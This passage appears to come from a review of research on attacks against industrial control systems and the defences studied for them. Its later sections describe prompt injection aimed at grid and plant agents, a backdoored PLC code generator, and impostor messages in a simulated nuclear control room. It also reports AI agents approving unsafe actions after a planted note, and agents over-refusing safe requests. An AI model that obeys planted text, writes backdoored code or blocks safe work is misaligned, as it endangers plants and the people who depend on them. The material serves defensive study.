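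Longer sequences also slowed the attacker. With the simpler method, successful attacks took 1 to 11 batches of false data when sequences contained two readings, and 5 to 39 when they contained 30. On artificial signals, the attacker could eventually make the detector accept almost anything, but often needed several times as much false data as the detector had originally trained on. Supplying that much data would take so long that a person might notice the attack, or ordinary changes in the plant might undo its effects.

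The two papers used the same pair of methods on data from the same plant, so their different results probably come from how the researchers set up the detectors and the attacks. The later paper usually set the alarm threshold at 0.2, with each signal scaled to a range of 1. When Kravchik and colleagues repeated attack attempts with a threshold of 0.1, many failed, and they estimated that a threshold of 0.05 would have produced no false alarms on SWaT. Each detector also modelled only three or four signals, which gave the attacker few relationships to preserve. Lowering the threshold seems to have almost no drawback on this recording, but it would soon produce false alarms in a plant whose behaviour drifts.

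### Delaying true readings

In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) delayed messages without changing the values they carried. They built a rig in which a Siemens PLC controls the mixing of liquids from two tanks in a third, and installed five kinds of neural-network detector. When messages arrive late, the valves open and close late, so the mixture is slightly wrong and the valves have to work more often.

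The attacker consists of two reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. One chooses when to act and how long to hold messages back, and the other chooses which messages. Both learn from a reward of the form

reward = α · disturbance + β · (1 − detectability)

where α and β set how much the attacker cares about damage and about staying hidden. The agents learned in a simulation, where they could set off alarms without consequences, and the researchers then ran them on the rig. A single agent that tried to do both jobs took more than twice as long to train, and the detectors caught it far more often, with an average recall of 42% instead of 6%.

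The researchers tested a bold and a cautious version of the attack. The table gives the range of the five detectors' recall against the cautious version, before and after a defence called adversarial training.

| Attacker | Recall before | Recall after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Delays messages at random | 84–99% | – |
| Black-box | 69–70% | 68–71% |
| Grey-box | 28–37% | 43–50% |
| White-box | 0.1% or less | 5–7% |

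Pasikhani and colleagues summarise the losses, relative to random delays, as 17 to 28% for the black-box attacker, 29 to 69% for the grey-box attacker and up to 99.95% for the white-box attacker. (Their full results put the top of the black-box range nearer 30%.)

Recall probably understates how badly the detectors did against the black-box attacker, because precision also fell, to about 51%. If half of the test data were attacks, a detector with those scores flagged about two-thirds of normal operation as attacks and could barely distinguish the two. The attacker may not have caused all of this decline, since hiding an attack does not make normal data look suspicious. The researchers also changed the detectors and the plant's behaviour between training the attacker and testing it.

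The physical effect was modest. Over 100 runs, the cautious version caused an average error of about 3% in the quantities the controller was trying to maintain, and the bold version about 9%. In a separate comparison of settings, the cautious attack lowered the plant's output by 4% and made its equipment cycle 8% more often. Errors of that size could ruin a batch of medicine and wear out valves early, but they are much less serious than a burst pipe or a blackout. The researchers expect the method to work less well on fast machinery and safety systems, where a delay of milliseconds can be noticeable.

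They did not test detectors based on physical invariants, which are rules that must hold whenever the plant is working properly. Such a rule might require water to start flowing within two seconds of a valve opening. A late message with a correct value passes any check on the value alone but could break such a rule. Pasikhani and colleagues suggest programming limits on such delays into the PLC itself, as a cheap and easily understood alarm.

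### What adversarial training recovers

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the detector, adds the attacks it missed to its training data, retrains it, and repeats. On the mixing rig, this helped most against the grey-box attacker. Recall against the black-box attacker hardly changed, although precision rose from about 51% to about 60%. The white-box attacker still evaded detection more than 90% of the time.

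Pasikhani and colleagues also tried combinations of defences and averaged recall over the different attacks. Three detectors voting together reached 33%. Adjusting the thresholds to recent conditions and smoothing the data raised this to 39%. Adversarial training raised it to 49% if the attacker stayed the same during training, and to 45% if the attacker kept adapting. The best combination, which added a detector trained by reinforcement learning, reached 52%, so it missed almost half of the attacks.

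Adversarial training also needs examples of attacks, which many plants do not have. Erba and colleagues attacked detectors that learn only from normal operation, and they conclude that adversarial training does not apply to these detectors. A utility could create artificial examples, but these would cover only the attacks its own staff had thought of.

### Which assumptions matter most

Some of these experiments changed one condition at a time, such as how much the attacker knew. That knowledge made an enormous difference on the mixing rig but almost none in the BATADAL tests, where recall was 0.14 against both white-box and black-box attackers who could alter everything. The black-box attacker in those tests had recorded the plant's normal traffic, which is much the same data that any detector of abnormal behaviour has to learn from. Keeping the detector's design secret therefore protects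 it less than it might seem if an attacker can listen to the network for a day.

Limiting the number of signals under the attacker's control helped the defender more consistently. On BATADAL, recall rose from 0.14 to 0.34 when the black-box attacker controlled only one PLC's sensors instead of all of them. A sensor that the attacker cannot alter helps because the false readings must agree with its readings to avoid detection. This is also why one extra signal was enough to defeat the hidden attack in the 2019 SWaT experiment.

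The largest disagreement is between Erba and colleagues, whose attacker hid disturbances easily, and Kravchik and Shabtai, whose attacker could hide them only by giving up the damage. Both included attackers with full knowledge of the detector. The results probably differ because the false readings reached the PLC in Kravchik and Shabtai's experiments but only the detector in Erba and colleagues', as in the example of the tank. None of these experiments ran the same attack on the same detector in both arrangements, so differences in plant, detector and search method may also have contributed. The risk to a utility therefore probably depends on whether an intruder could reach the link between the PLCs and the detector, or only the sensors in the field.

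### Misleading a demand forecast

Forecasters are harder to check than detectors. A second sensor can immediately show the true level of a tank, but a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand can't be checked until tomorrow, after operators have already scheduled the power plants.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Repair and Audit*, get around this by splitting the recent data in two. They have the forecaster predict the later part from the earlier part and compare its prediction with the reported readings. The forecasters they study are large pretrained models that can predict demand with few or no local examples. The attacker controls some of the meters and can query the forecaster, but cannot see inside it. One attack uses repeated queries to find small changes that mislead the forecaster, and the other generates abnormal but realistic sequences of readings.

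The researchers left the forecasters unchanged and put a separate detector in front of them. Six small models in the detector each examine one kind of evidence, such as the time of day or the spread of the predictions. A seventh combines their outputs and accepts or rejects the data. The researchers trained all seven together with reinforcement learning. They decided against adversarial training, which they consider compute-intensive for models of this size and likely to overfit to the attacks used in training.

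The best version had F1 scores from 0.92 to 1.00 on three sets of electricity data, from American grid regions, Romania and individual customers. An ordinary neural network trained on labelled examples with the same inputs scored 0.951, against 0.965 for the agents, so most of the performance does not depend on the multi-agent design. The agents reduced the share of normal data wrongly rejected from 3.4% to 2.2%, which matters for a system that runs all day. Their training data came from the same two attack methods as the test data, so the scores do not measure how well they would recognise a third method.

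Rejecting suspicious data would leave the operator without a forecast, so the system tries to repair the data instead. It finds a similar stretch in the same customer's history and uses that stretch to decide how strongly to smooth the rejected readings. Shi and colleagues measure the remaining error on a scale where 0 is a perfect repair and 1 is the error of a flat line at the true average. Repair reduced the error by 35 to 83%, but even in the best case the average error was still 1.58, so the repaired readings were on average less accurate than the flat line.

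The forecasts recovered better than the readings did. Under the repeated-query attack on the American data, repair reduced one forecaster's error from 0.83 to 0.42, measured against what it would have predicted from clean data, but reduced another's only from 0.66 to 0.59. The researchers did not simulate how operators would have scheduled power plants from any of these forecasts, so the practical effect of the remaining errors is unknown.

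Repair also worked least well in unusual conditions. In ordinary conditions, the system classified 94% of the rejected data as repairable, and 2% of its repairs made the forecast noticeably worse. During rare events, it classified only 55% as repairable, and nearly 10% of its repairs had that effect. A customer's history contains few heatwaves or cold spells, which are also when operators most need a good forecast.

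### A language model that reads the logs

The same paper includes an auditing agent, which searches the logs of grid equipment for signs of an attack and reports to a human auditor. Shi and colleagues tested it separately from the forecasting defence, on 30 days of simulated logs. The agent was Claude Code, a language-model assistant that can work through files and code. It received a list of the four attack types that might be present. In one version it also received worked examples from another simulated grid, and the system discarded any finding that did not cite a real log entry.

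| Type of attack | Attacks in the logs | Found without examples | Found with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands modelled on Industroyer | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| False measurements that mislead the control centre | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Disruption hidden behind replayed measurements | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Blocked communication with substations | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 9 | 14 |

The examples helped the agent recognise replayed measurements but not other false measurements, half of which it still missed. There were so few attacks that one or two different outcomes would change these shares considerably.

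On 180 stretches of normal logs, the version with examples raised 5 false alarms and the version without them raised 12. A set of fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised 8 false alarms. A language model that read the logs once, without first drawing up a plan for a person to approve, found 13 attacks but raised 16 false alarms. When the researchers cut off a quarter of each log, the share of attacks the agent found fell from 78% to 67%. Checking the citations did not solve this problem, because the check confirms only that a log entry exists, and an agent can cite a real entry and still be wrong about what happened.

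## Tests of language-model agents connected to plant and grid systems

The log-auditing agent can only write a report, so its mistakes do no harm until a person acts on them. Engineers can also connect a language model to tools that program a controller, calculate the effect of opening a power line, or send the command to open it. Planted text or a false reading could then lead to a physical action without a person deciding to take it.

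### Deployment by late 2026

Grid operators have so far used such tools mostly for office work. PJM uses one, HyperQ, to review applications to connect new power plants, for example to check that a developer has the right to use the site. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), lists outage planning, forecasting and operator training among other possible uses, but says PJM is not discussing autonomous operation of the grid. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that uneven results, and results that nobody can audit, are holding back wider use. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US government is funding some tools that support operators in real time, so the tools may move closer to the control room.

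Siemens and other companies already sell tools that generate code for PLCs. A research system, *AutoPLC* (2024), plans a program in steps, looks up similar programs and tries the result in the manufacturer's own software. On a set of 914 tasks, more than 90% of its programs compiled, at an average cost of $0.13 each. A program that compiles is well formed but may still control the process badly.

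Agents that issue grid commands appear mainly in research. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) lists four agents that can carry out actions. Three have no reported fixed check on the physical effect of each action, and the fourth tried its actions in a sandbox before carrying them out.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the operator's request, the company's rules and the text of any document as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It cannot reliably tell which parts of that sequence are instructions it should follow, and prompt injection exploits this. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants text in something the model will read later, such as an email or a web page. If the model is an agent, the planted text can affect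 which tool it uses, what values it enters and how it interprets the results. In a control centre, the text could arrive in a supplier's manual, a repair ticket or a note attached to an alarm.

Telling the model to ignore all instructions in documents would not solve the problem, because an agent that handles work orders has to act on the instructions in them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) calls such jobs context-dependent tasks and introduces a benchmark for them because existing tests of defences neglected them. It also finds that attacks have moved from white-box experiments on bare models to black-box attacks on working agents.

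In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, the security researcher veganmosfet describes a July 2025 demonstration on a mock SCADA system. An assistant with write access treated untrusted text as an instruction and acted on the simulated plant without its user intending it. The connecting software had no bug. veganmosfet recommends read-only access by default and explicit confirmation of every action. Confirmation only helps if people read the requests, and in the scenario the engineer had tired of them and approved them all in advance. A single demonstration doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed, and the damaged machines in the accompanying story are fictional.

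A planted error can also do harm more slowly. Companies use language models to turn existing technical documents into new ones, so a false value in a specification could pass into a compliance document and then into engineering decisions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) found no earlier literature on targeted injection into industrial documents of this kind.

### A code generator with a backdoor

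An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can compromise the model without inserting text into a plant's documents. In *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, An, Xiaoxia and colleagues (2026) poisoned language models that write PLC code by training them further on requests paired with harmful programs. Each request contained a trigger, an innocent-looking feature of the wording. This training creates a backdoor that makes the model produce harmful code when a request contains the trigger.

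The attack succeeded 82.92% of the time on average across several models. The harmful programs were more than 95% similar in meaning to harmless ones and passed quality validation. Existing defences did not work against the trigger. These figures describe the code the models wrote and don't measure how much of it would get past a plant's engineers and into a working PLC.

High similarity does not make a program safe, because a small change can be enough to cause a failure. A program for the town's tank might run the pump correctly in every ordinary test but fail to stop it in one rare condition. An and colleagues call for more cautious use and dedicated defences. One candidate is formal verification, in which software checks every possible run of a program against a stated rule, such as "the pump never runs when the tank is full". This works even when the code looks harmless, but only for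 rules someone has thought to write down.

### A simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models all five jobs in a simulated nuclear control room, including a senior operator with final authority and an independent safety advisor. The attacker could send messages over up to ten turns as an outsider, a supposed colleague, a supplier or a compromised assistant. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, as determined by the simulator rather than by another model.

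Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, and between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded against each model. Fifty attacks succeeded against at least one model but none succeeded against all four, so requiring a panel of all four to agree on every action might have stopped every attack. Lee and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on the panel's protection, since an attacker could adapt to it. Requiring unanimity could also block an action that the plant urgently needs.

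Tests with recorded attacks probably understate the danger. When the attacker generated new messages against each model, the success rate rose from 11.4% to 23.7% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 8.7% to 37.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two sets of tests covered slightly different conditions, but the increase was large enough that Claude Haiku 4.5, the most robust of the four models tested against recorded attacks, was the weaker of the two tested against new ones.

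Adding ten extra safeguards at once, including a two-person rule and a check on the sender's identity, lowered the attack success rate by 6.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the most heavily defended setting, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 43.1% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. The safety advisor ran on the same model as the rest of the team, and the Claude advisor approved many requests from impostors that the GPT advisor vetoed. Each setting had only 72 sessions per model and one random seed, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain.

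### Simulating a command before releasing it

A check that ignores the model's reasoning avoids some of this variation. In Rafy's TwinGridShield, the agent can only propose a command from a short list. A program then calculates what the grid would look like afterwards, using the linear power-flow equations, and releases the command only if

f̂(x, a) ∈ S

where x is the present state of the grid, a is the command, f̂ is the simulation and S is the set of states that break no limit. The limits cover overloaded lines, isolated parts of the network, generator output and disconnected customers. If the result falls outside S, nothing happens and the program alerts a person. It doesn't matter whether a planted instruction, a misunderstanding or bad arithmetic led to the command.

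Rafy ran 1,000 trials on the 14-bus system, half of them under attack. The trials used no language model. Instead, a random process generated the proposals and was set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time under attack, which produced 421 unsafe proposals. A filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 of them through, and the simulation let none through. The same equations determined which proposals were unsafe and which to release, so the simulation's perfect score mainly confirms that the program applies those equations consistently.

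A more informative experiment ran the simulation on inaccurate data. When actual demand at each bus differed from measured demand by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.63% of unsafe actions. When the lines' actual capacity was 20% below the recorded capacity, it accepted 30.09%.

*SiLR* (2026) tested a related check in 60 attacked and 15 normal episodes. Some attacks fed the agent false reports that all readings were normal. The check recalculated limit violations from the live simulator, so the false reports could not affect its result. A real control centre has only a state estimate, which an attacker may have falsified.

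### When the agent and the check share false data

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studied that case on a 123-bus distribution feeder, the part of a network that supplies streets and buildings, with 26 solar installations. Operators sometimes limit solar output because it raises the local voltage. In 1,654 cases, someone asked to lift such a limit, and a simulation checked whether the voltage would stay below 1.05 times its nominal value.

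Suppose the voltage is really 1.042 and the extra solar power will raise it by 0.012 to 1.054, which is too high. An attacker lowers the estimated voltage to 1.036 by falsifying the solar installations' reports. The agent then predicts 1.048 and proposes the action, and the simulation approves it because it starts from the same estimate. A second or third agent using that estimate would also agree. Few other readings on the feeder cross-check the solar reports, so falsifying them hardly changes the residual.

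Customers' smart meters send their readings through a separate channel. Xia had the check add the predicted rise to readings from four well-chosen meters, and approve the request only if every total stayed within the limit:

y + Δv̂ ≤ 1.05

Here y is a meter's reading and Δv̂ is the predicted rise. In the example, an accurate meter reads 1.042 and adding the predicted rise gives 1.054, so the check rejects the request. The table compares this check with other methods. The attack results come from 147 unsafe requests.

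| Method | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asking the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Looking for conflict between smart meters and the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Adding the predicted rise to smart-meter readings | 3% | 21% |

The rejections of safe requests are less of a drawback than they appear, because every safe request in the study lay within 1% of the limit. The check would rarely reject safe requests further from the limit.

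Using the meters as extra inputs to the state estimator worked less well than the direct check. When both methods were tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests, 32% of unsafe requests passed with the estimator and 8% with the direct check. The estimator weighed the four true readings against many false ones and typically removed only 16% of the attacker's shift. In the example, that would move the estimate from 1.036 to about 1.037, and the request would still pass.

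Xia then designed attacks against the new check. The check had reliable evidence about the present voltage, but its prediction also depended on data the attacker controlled. By misreporting how much power the solar installations were already producing, the attacker could make the predicted voltage rise too small, and 87% of unsafe requests passed. Calculating the rise from the operator's own commands prevented this, and the best attack found after that change got 20% of unsafe requests through.

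### How real agents behaved

In the same study, three Claude models handled the requests, using tools that labelled the source of each reading and gave access to the smart meters. The models usually read the meters unprompted, noticed the conflict with the false estimate, and reduced, refused or referred the request. Xia had expected them to trust the estimate, as a simple scripted program did every time. None of the 174 unsafe requests under two kinds of false data led to a voltage violation. The models' caution also meant that they released only 68 to 76% of the solar power that was safe to release.

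The models were less reliable when the data included a note that verification was unnecessary. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. Requiring every decision to pass the meter-based check removed all three unsafe approvals.

Wrong records were harder to deal with than false readings. A distribution feeder has three phases, or separate live wires, and the records sometimes list a solar installation on the wrong one. The simulation then predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place, and smart-meter readings are little help because the utility uses the same records to interpret them. In another experiment, two of the models could choose whether to run the check, and they ran it in at least 93% of episodes. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because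 nearly all came from actions the check had wrongly approved, mostly where the phase records were wrong.

### Checking what agents tell each other

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) checks the messages between agents as well as the final command. On a simulated rural feeder with 97 medium-voltage buses, one agent forecasts demand and renewable output, another estimates voltages, and a small language model controls batteries and renewable generation. The agents' statements have to fit the measurements and the laws of power flow. For example, forecast demand plus losses, minus local generation, should match the power entering the feeder. A learned model uses the mismatches to flag statements as wrong, and the system then replaces them or corrects the command.

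The researchers inserted errors such as wrong units, swapped locations and outdated values. They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. GridAnchor scored 0.846 and the best of six ordinary detectors scored 0.837, a difference that could be due to chance. Another method, which compared answers from several copies of each agent and was given the error size that counted as wrong, scored 0.874.

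Over 16 simulated days, the unprotected agents carried out an average of 37.7 faulty actions per run. GridAnchor prevented all of them and kept every voltage within limits. Three simpler detectors also prevented every faulty action when combined with the same correction procedure, so much of the benefit probably comes from that procedure.

The test used artificial mistakes rather than attacks. Only 3 of 257 episodes of error in the forecaster or estimator led to an unsafe action, but an attacker would look for errors that do. GridAnchor was also worst at recognising old messages that were consistent with one another, with a score of 0.224, so a replay attack might well get past it. The language model had only 830,000 parameters and performed a single narrow task, so its mistakes may not resemble those of a large commercial model.

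### How far the results carry

All of these grid and control-room results come from simulations. Lee and colleagues' plant is an abstract text simulator that can't show how a real reactor would behave. Xia's feeder is a series of snapshots in which smart meters respond without delay, though real meters can take minutes. The simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often an attack would succeed in a working plant, because a failure in a simple setting is enough to disprove a claim that a defence always works.

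The people who designed the defences also wrote most of the attacks. Xia reduced this problem by fixing the attack method before testing it on 300 new cases, but the attacker had only 18 candidates to choose from in each case. Someone with more time and no stake in the defence might find another route like the one that got 87% of unsafe requests through.

Results for particular models also become outdated quickly. Lee and colleagues published their tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 in June 2026, and by November Xia was testing Haiku 5.5. Their tasks were too different to show whether the newer model resists manipulation better. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a testbed that addresses part of this problem. Users can change an agent's instructions, tools or surroundings one at a time, or make a task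 harder until the agent fails. A utility could repeat such tests whenever its supplier updates the model.

Rafy, Xia, and Lee and colleagues cite no real incident in which prompt injection, a poisoned code generator or an agent misled by false data harmed a working plant. Few agents yet have enough access to cause such harm. An incident could also go unnoticed because of poor records. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

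## Simulator experiments with operators, controllers and pilots

Few language models can yet act on a working plant by themselves, so an attacker who wants a harmful command issued usually has to deceive a person. Because researchers can't safely test this on a live grid or a passenger flight, they put operators, controllers and pilots in simulators, falsify the displays and record what people do. There are only a few such studies, and several had fewer than ten participants.

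### A false fault in an electricity company's laboratory

In *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems*, Kleinmann, Amichay and colleagues (2017) showed how a false display can lead an operator to cause a blackout. They used a test laboratory of the Israel Electric Corporation with a real HMI and eleven real PLCs that controlled switches on two simulated distribution lines. Two normally open connections between the lines let either line supply the other's customers after a fault.

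The attacker could change messages between the HMI and the PLCs in both directions. The HMI first showed no current and no voltage on one line, as if it had failed. About 35 seconds later, the operator began the usual response, which is to disconnect the line from its normal supply and connect it to the other line. From then on, the attacker swapped the operator's "open" and "close" commands and falsified the readings to match what the operator had intended. By the end, the HMI showed normal current, although the line was disconnected and its customers had no power.

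The readings looked like an ordinary fault, and the operator's commands were the normal response to one. Kleinmann and colleagues therefore argue that anomaly detectors would not flag the attack, and that the only real remedy is to protect the messages cryptographically. But their recordings suggest that a program could have exposed the attack by comparing the values at the two ends of the connection over a separate channel, since those values differed throughout.

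The paper reports that the attacks "all successfully fooled the operator" but not how many operators took part or what they knew beforehand. The demonstration shows that the attack works on real equipment, but not how often experienced staff would fall for it. The attack also required enough access to the system that the attacker could have sent harmful commands directly.

### Nuclear control rooms

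Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, tested whether false readings would stop operators from keeping a reactor safe. Their pilot study for Sandia National Laboratories used a full simulation of a pressurised-water reactor and one crew of two licensed operators. In each of two accidents, an open valve drained cooling water from the reactor. The crew faced each accident once with true readings and twice with indicators that falsely showed normal conditions. Other malfunctions between the accidents made them harder to anticipate.

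The core had enough cooling in every run. The operators' ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false readings, but with only two operators almost no difference would have been significant. In one of the accidents, they rated their workload highest when the readings were true. That run came first, when they were still having trouble finding the right panels.

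The operators noticed that some indicators didn't respond properly to their actions, and joked after one run that "it could be a cyber-attack". They spent the first day trying to work out what was wrong. Later they followed the written procedures instead, which they said was closer to their real job. At a working plant, an incident team diagnoses the cause once the reactor is stable. The simulated plant's automatic safety systems also activated, so the operators' actions were not the only reason the core stayed cool.

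*The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) reports a simulator study by IFE, a Norwegian energy research institute, on whether it helps to warn operators of a possible cyber incident. Eight nuclear operators each worked alone through four scenarios, in which the failures could have had a technical or a malicious cause. The researchers gave the warning before the last two scenarios. It made no significant difference to the operators' workload, confidence or understanding of the situation.

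The warning may still have made some operators more suspicious. Three operators raised the possibility of a cyberattack, four times in total and always after the warning. One asked for a check on a fault to "make sure it's not a cyber security threat". However, the warning always came before the last two runs, so the operators had also had more practice by then.

### Air traffic controllers and pilots

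Air traffic controllers can be just as slow to suspect an attack. Nystad also describes an online table-top exercise in which five licensed controllers from the Norwegian operator Avinor discussed a series of radar pictures. The second scenario seemed to involve technical trouble. In the third, the radar showed three aircraft at obviously wrong altitudes. In the last, aircraft jumped to earlier positions, one appeared twice, and finally a message from the intruders appeared on the screen. The controllers did not suspect an attack until this last scenario. They then stopped treating the problem as technical and tried to make it possible for the planes to land without their help.

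The largest study of professionals is *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020). Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 each flew a practice flight and then three flights with false signals. On one flight, the collision-avoidance system reported aircraft that did not exist. On another, the ground-proximity system warned of rising terrain just before landing. On the third, the radio beam that guides the descent led towards the far end of the runway.

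| False signal | First response | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Collision alerts | All but one pilot followed the instructions to climb or descend | 15 turned the instructions off but kept traffic warnings; 11 switched the whole system off |
| Ground-proximity alarm | 20 aborted the landing; 10 landed anyway | 12 switched the system off |
| Landing beam | 26 aborted the landing; 4 corrected their course by sight and landed | All but a few of the 26 landed on the second attempt, mostly without the false beam |

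The pilots switched off the attacked safety system in 23 of the 60 flights with false collision or ground-proximity alerts. *Safety vs. Security* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives the same proportion, 38%. This figure excludes the flights with the false landing beam.

No flight ended in a serious incident, but the false beam was hard to spot because no alarm sounded and the approach looked normal at first. Pilots who aborted the landing did so at an average height of 930 feet, a little over a minute before touchdown. Several said poor visibility would have left them much less time. The false collision alerts worried the pilots most, and 28 of the 30 felt these had made the aircraft less safe. Two pilots turned back to the departure airport.

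Student pilots performed worse when their navigation data was false. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had thirty students each fly three short flights in a simulated light aircraft. On one flight, false guidance led towards the wrong airport. On another, it led towards the wrong runway, and the display showed too high a speed. On the third, the displayed speed fell to zero soon after take-off.

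All the students appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The nine most experienced reacted after an average of 42 seconds, and the seven beginners after 52. Experienced students also avoided more of the dangerous outcomes, such as nearly stalling or approaching the runway too low. Students who reacted sooner didn't always identify the cause correctly.

Durieux and colleagues counted students as failing if they blamed the airspeed indicator and followed the wrong procedure. This test was harsh because aircraft normally measure airspeed by air pressure, not GPS, so a faulty indicator was a reasonable guess. The researchers also recorded signs of biased thinking, such as looking only for evidence that fitted a first guess. A single analyst judged these signs with an untested method, and the researchers treat the results only as ideas for further study.

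### Why operators first assume a fault

Nystad reports interviews with 20 nuclear operators and managers in the United States and Sweden, who said they would investigate any abnormal reading but would first assume a technical failure. In a study for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, Scholtz, Franklin and colleagues (2016) interviewed and observed grid dispatchers. Their paper, *Cybersecurity Awareness in the Power Grid*, found that dispatchers have to react too quickly to check an incident for signs of an attack during their first response. Detecting an attack takes several people in different roles, some of them at other organisations in the region.

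Assuming a fault is also usually correct. Suppose a control room has 200 equipment faults a year and one attack every ten years. Before anyone looks at the symptoms, the odds that an incident is a fault are

200 : 0.1 = 2,000 : 1

Now suppose the operator notices a symptom that is 100 times likelier in an attack than in a fault. The odds fall to

2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 : 1

The symptom is strong evidence of an attack, but 20 out of 21 incidents that show it are still faults, so an operator who called one an attack would nearly always be wrong.

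If a second symptom is also 100 times more likely in an attack than in a fault, and faults produce the two symptoms independently, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of an attack. The nuclear staff named signs of this kind, such as simultaneous failures in unrelated systems or a mouse pointer that moves by itself. But if both systems share a power supply, one ordinary fault can disable them together, and the second symptom adds very little evidence of an attack.

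An attacker can also avoid unusual symptoms, as Kleinmann and colleagues did by imitating a common line fault. Such a fault looks about the same on the screen whether it is real or faked, so the odds would stay close to 2,000 to 1 however carefully the operator studied it. Only evidence from outside the falsified display, such as a call to someone beside the line, could change the odds.

An operator can make that call without believing an attack is under way. Suppose the first symptom appears in every attack and in 1% of faults, which fits the ratio of 100. Over ten years, it would appear about 20 times because of faults and once because of an attack, so checking every time would take about 21 phone calls. If each call takes a few minutes, catching the one attack is worth the time, provided the operator can call before doing anything irreversible.

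### Acting safely without knowing the cause

Nuclear procedures partly remove the need to diagnose the cause of an incident. *Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) explains that they specify which values to check and which actions will bring the plant to a safe state. If the reactor is losing water, the operators have to keep the core cool whether a valve has failed or someone has opened it. The staff Nystad interviewed had no separate operator-level procedures for cyber incidents and would have used the existing ones.

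This works only if the recommended action is safe under both explanations. Aborting a landing is usually safe. It uses fuel and delays the landing, and a steep climb can bring the aircraft close to others, but the pilot gains time to find another way to land. Disconnecting a power line is riskier because, although it helps to restore supply if the line has failed, it may be what the attacker wants if the line is healthy.

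When the HMI shows that the town's tank is nearly empty, the operator needs an independent measurement of the level, because neither running nor stopping the pump is safe for long. Running it will make the tank overflow if the reading is false, and stopping it will let the level fall by two metres an hour if the reading is true. A procedure that calls for this measurement would help more than one that tells the operator to suspect an attack.

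Procedures also depend on readings, and operators who follow them passively may continue after the displayed values have stopped making sense. Nystad warns that operators must keep interpreting the situation and forming their own hypotheses. The Sandia crew noticed inconsistent indicators but, with only two people, had little chance to investigate them. The participants said crews normally have about five people, which would have left someone freer to compare readings or call staff elsewhere in the plant.

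### False alarms and the loss of trust

The A320 experiment is the best evidence that an attacker can make people distrust a working safety system. Some pilots said they normally receive at most one instruction a year to avoid another aircraft. During the attack, those who eventually turned the instructions off received an average of 4.5 before doing so, an effect one pilot described as "crying wolf".

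The decision to lower the alert level was reasonable. An instruction from a system that usually gives one a year is strong evidence of danger, but it is hardly evidence at all when it follows several others within half an hour and air traffic control can see no other aircraft. Obeying it also takes attention away from flying. The pilots had no checklist for repeated false alerts, and most thought that lowering the alert level was the best choice available, although it left them less protected against a real collision.

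Smith and colleagues did not follow the false alerts with a real aircraft on a collision course, so their experiment measured the loss of trust but not how many pilots would then have missed a real danger. The risk may also depend on where the attack happens. Most pilots who switched off the ground-proximity system knew exactly where they were, and the land around the simulated airport was mostly flat.

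Operators can lose trust in alarms without any attack. An anomaly detector that checks one set of readings a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones will produce 864 false flags a day. Consecutive flags may merge into fewer alarms, but even a few dozen a day would give operators little reason to investigate each one. The false-alarm rate can be far higher once the plant's behaviour has drifted, as the SWaT recordings showed. An attacker who feeds in false readings might not have to evade such a detector, because operators may ignore its alarms.

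### Training people to recognise attacks

A PNNL press release, *New system trains good grid operators with bad data* (2006), describes a course for experienced operators from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the north-western United States. The operators worked a simulated shift with faulty instruments or false signals, received training on cyber threats and then worked another shift. PNNL had been surprised to learn that commercial grid simulators did not normally include bad data.

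Jeff Dagle, an engineer on the project, said operators found new courses of action and solved problems faster after the training. Their responses still varied considerably. The release gives no measurements and doesn't mention a comparison group that repeated the exercise without training, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

*Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers learned to identify six types of false or suspicious aircraft behaviour, such as duplicate aircraft and wrong altitudes. The controllers did a practice run and then two scored runs, with a short briefing before the first scored run and a training video before the second. Seven of the eight improved, and the average score rose from −391 to −199. Hagl and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could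 have come from the video, from practice or from both.

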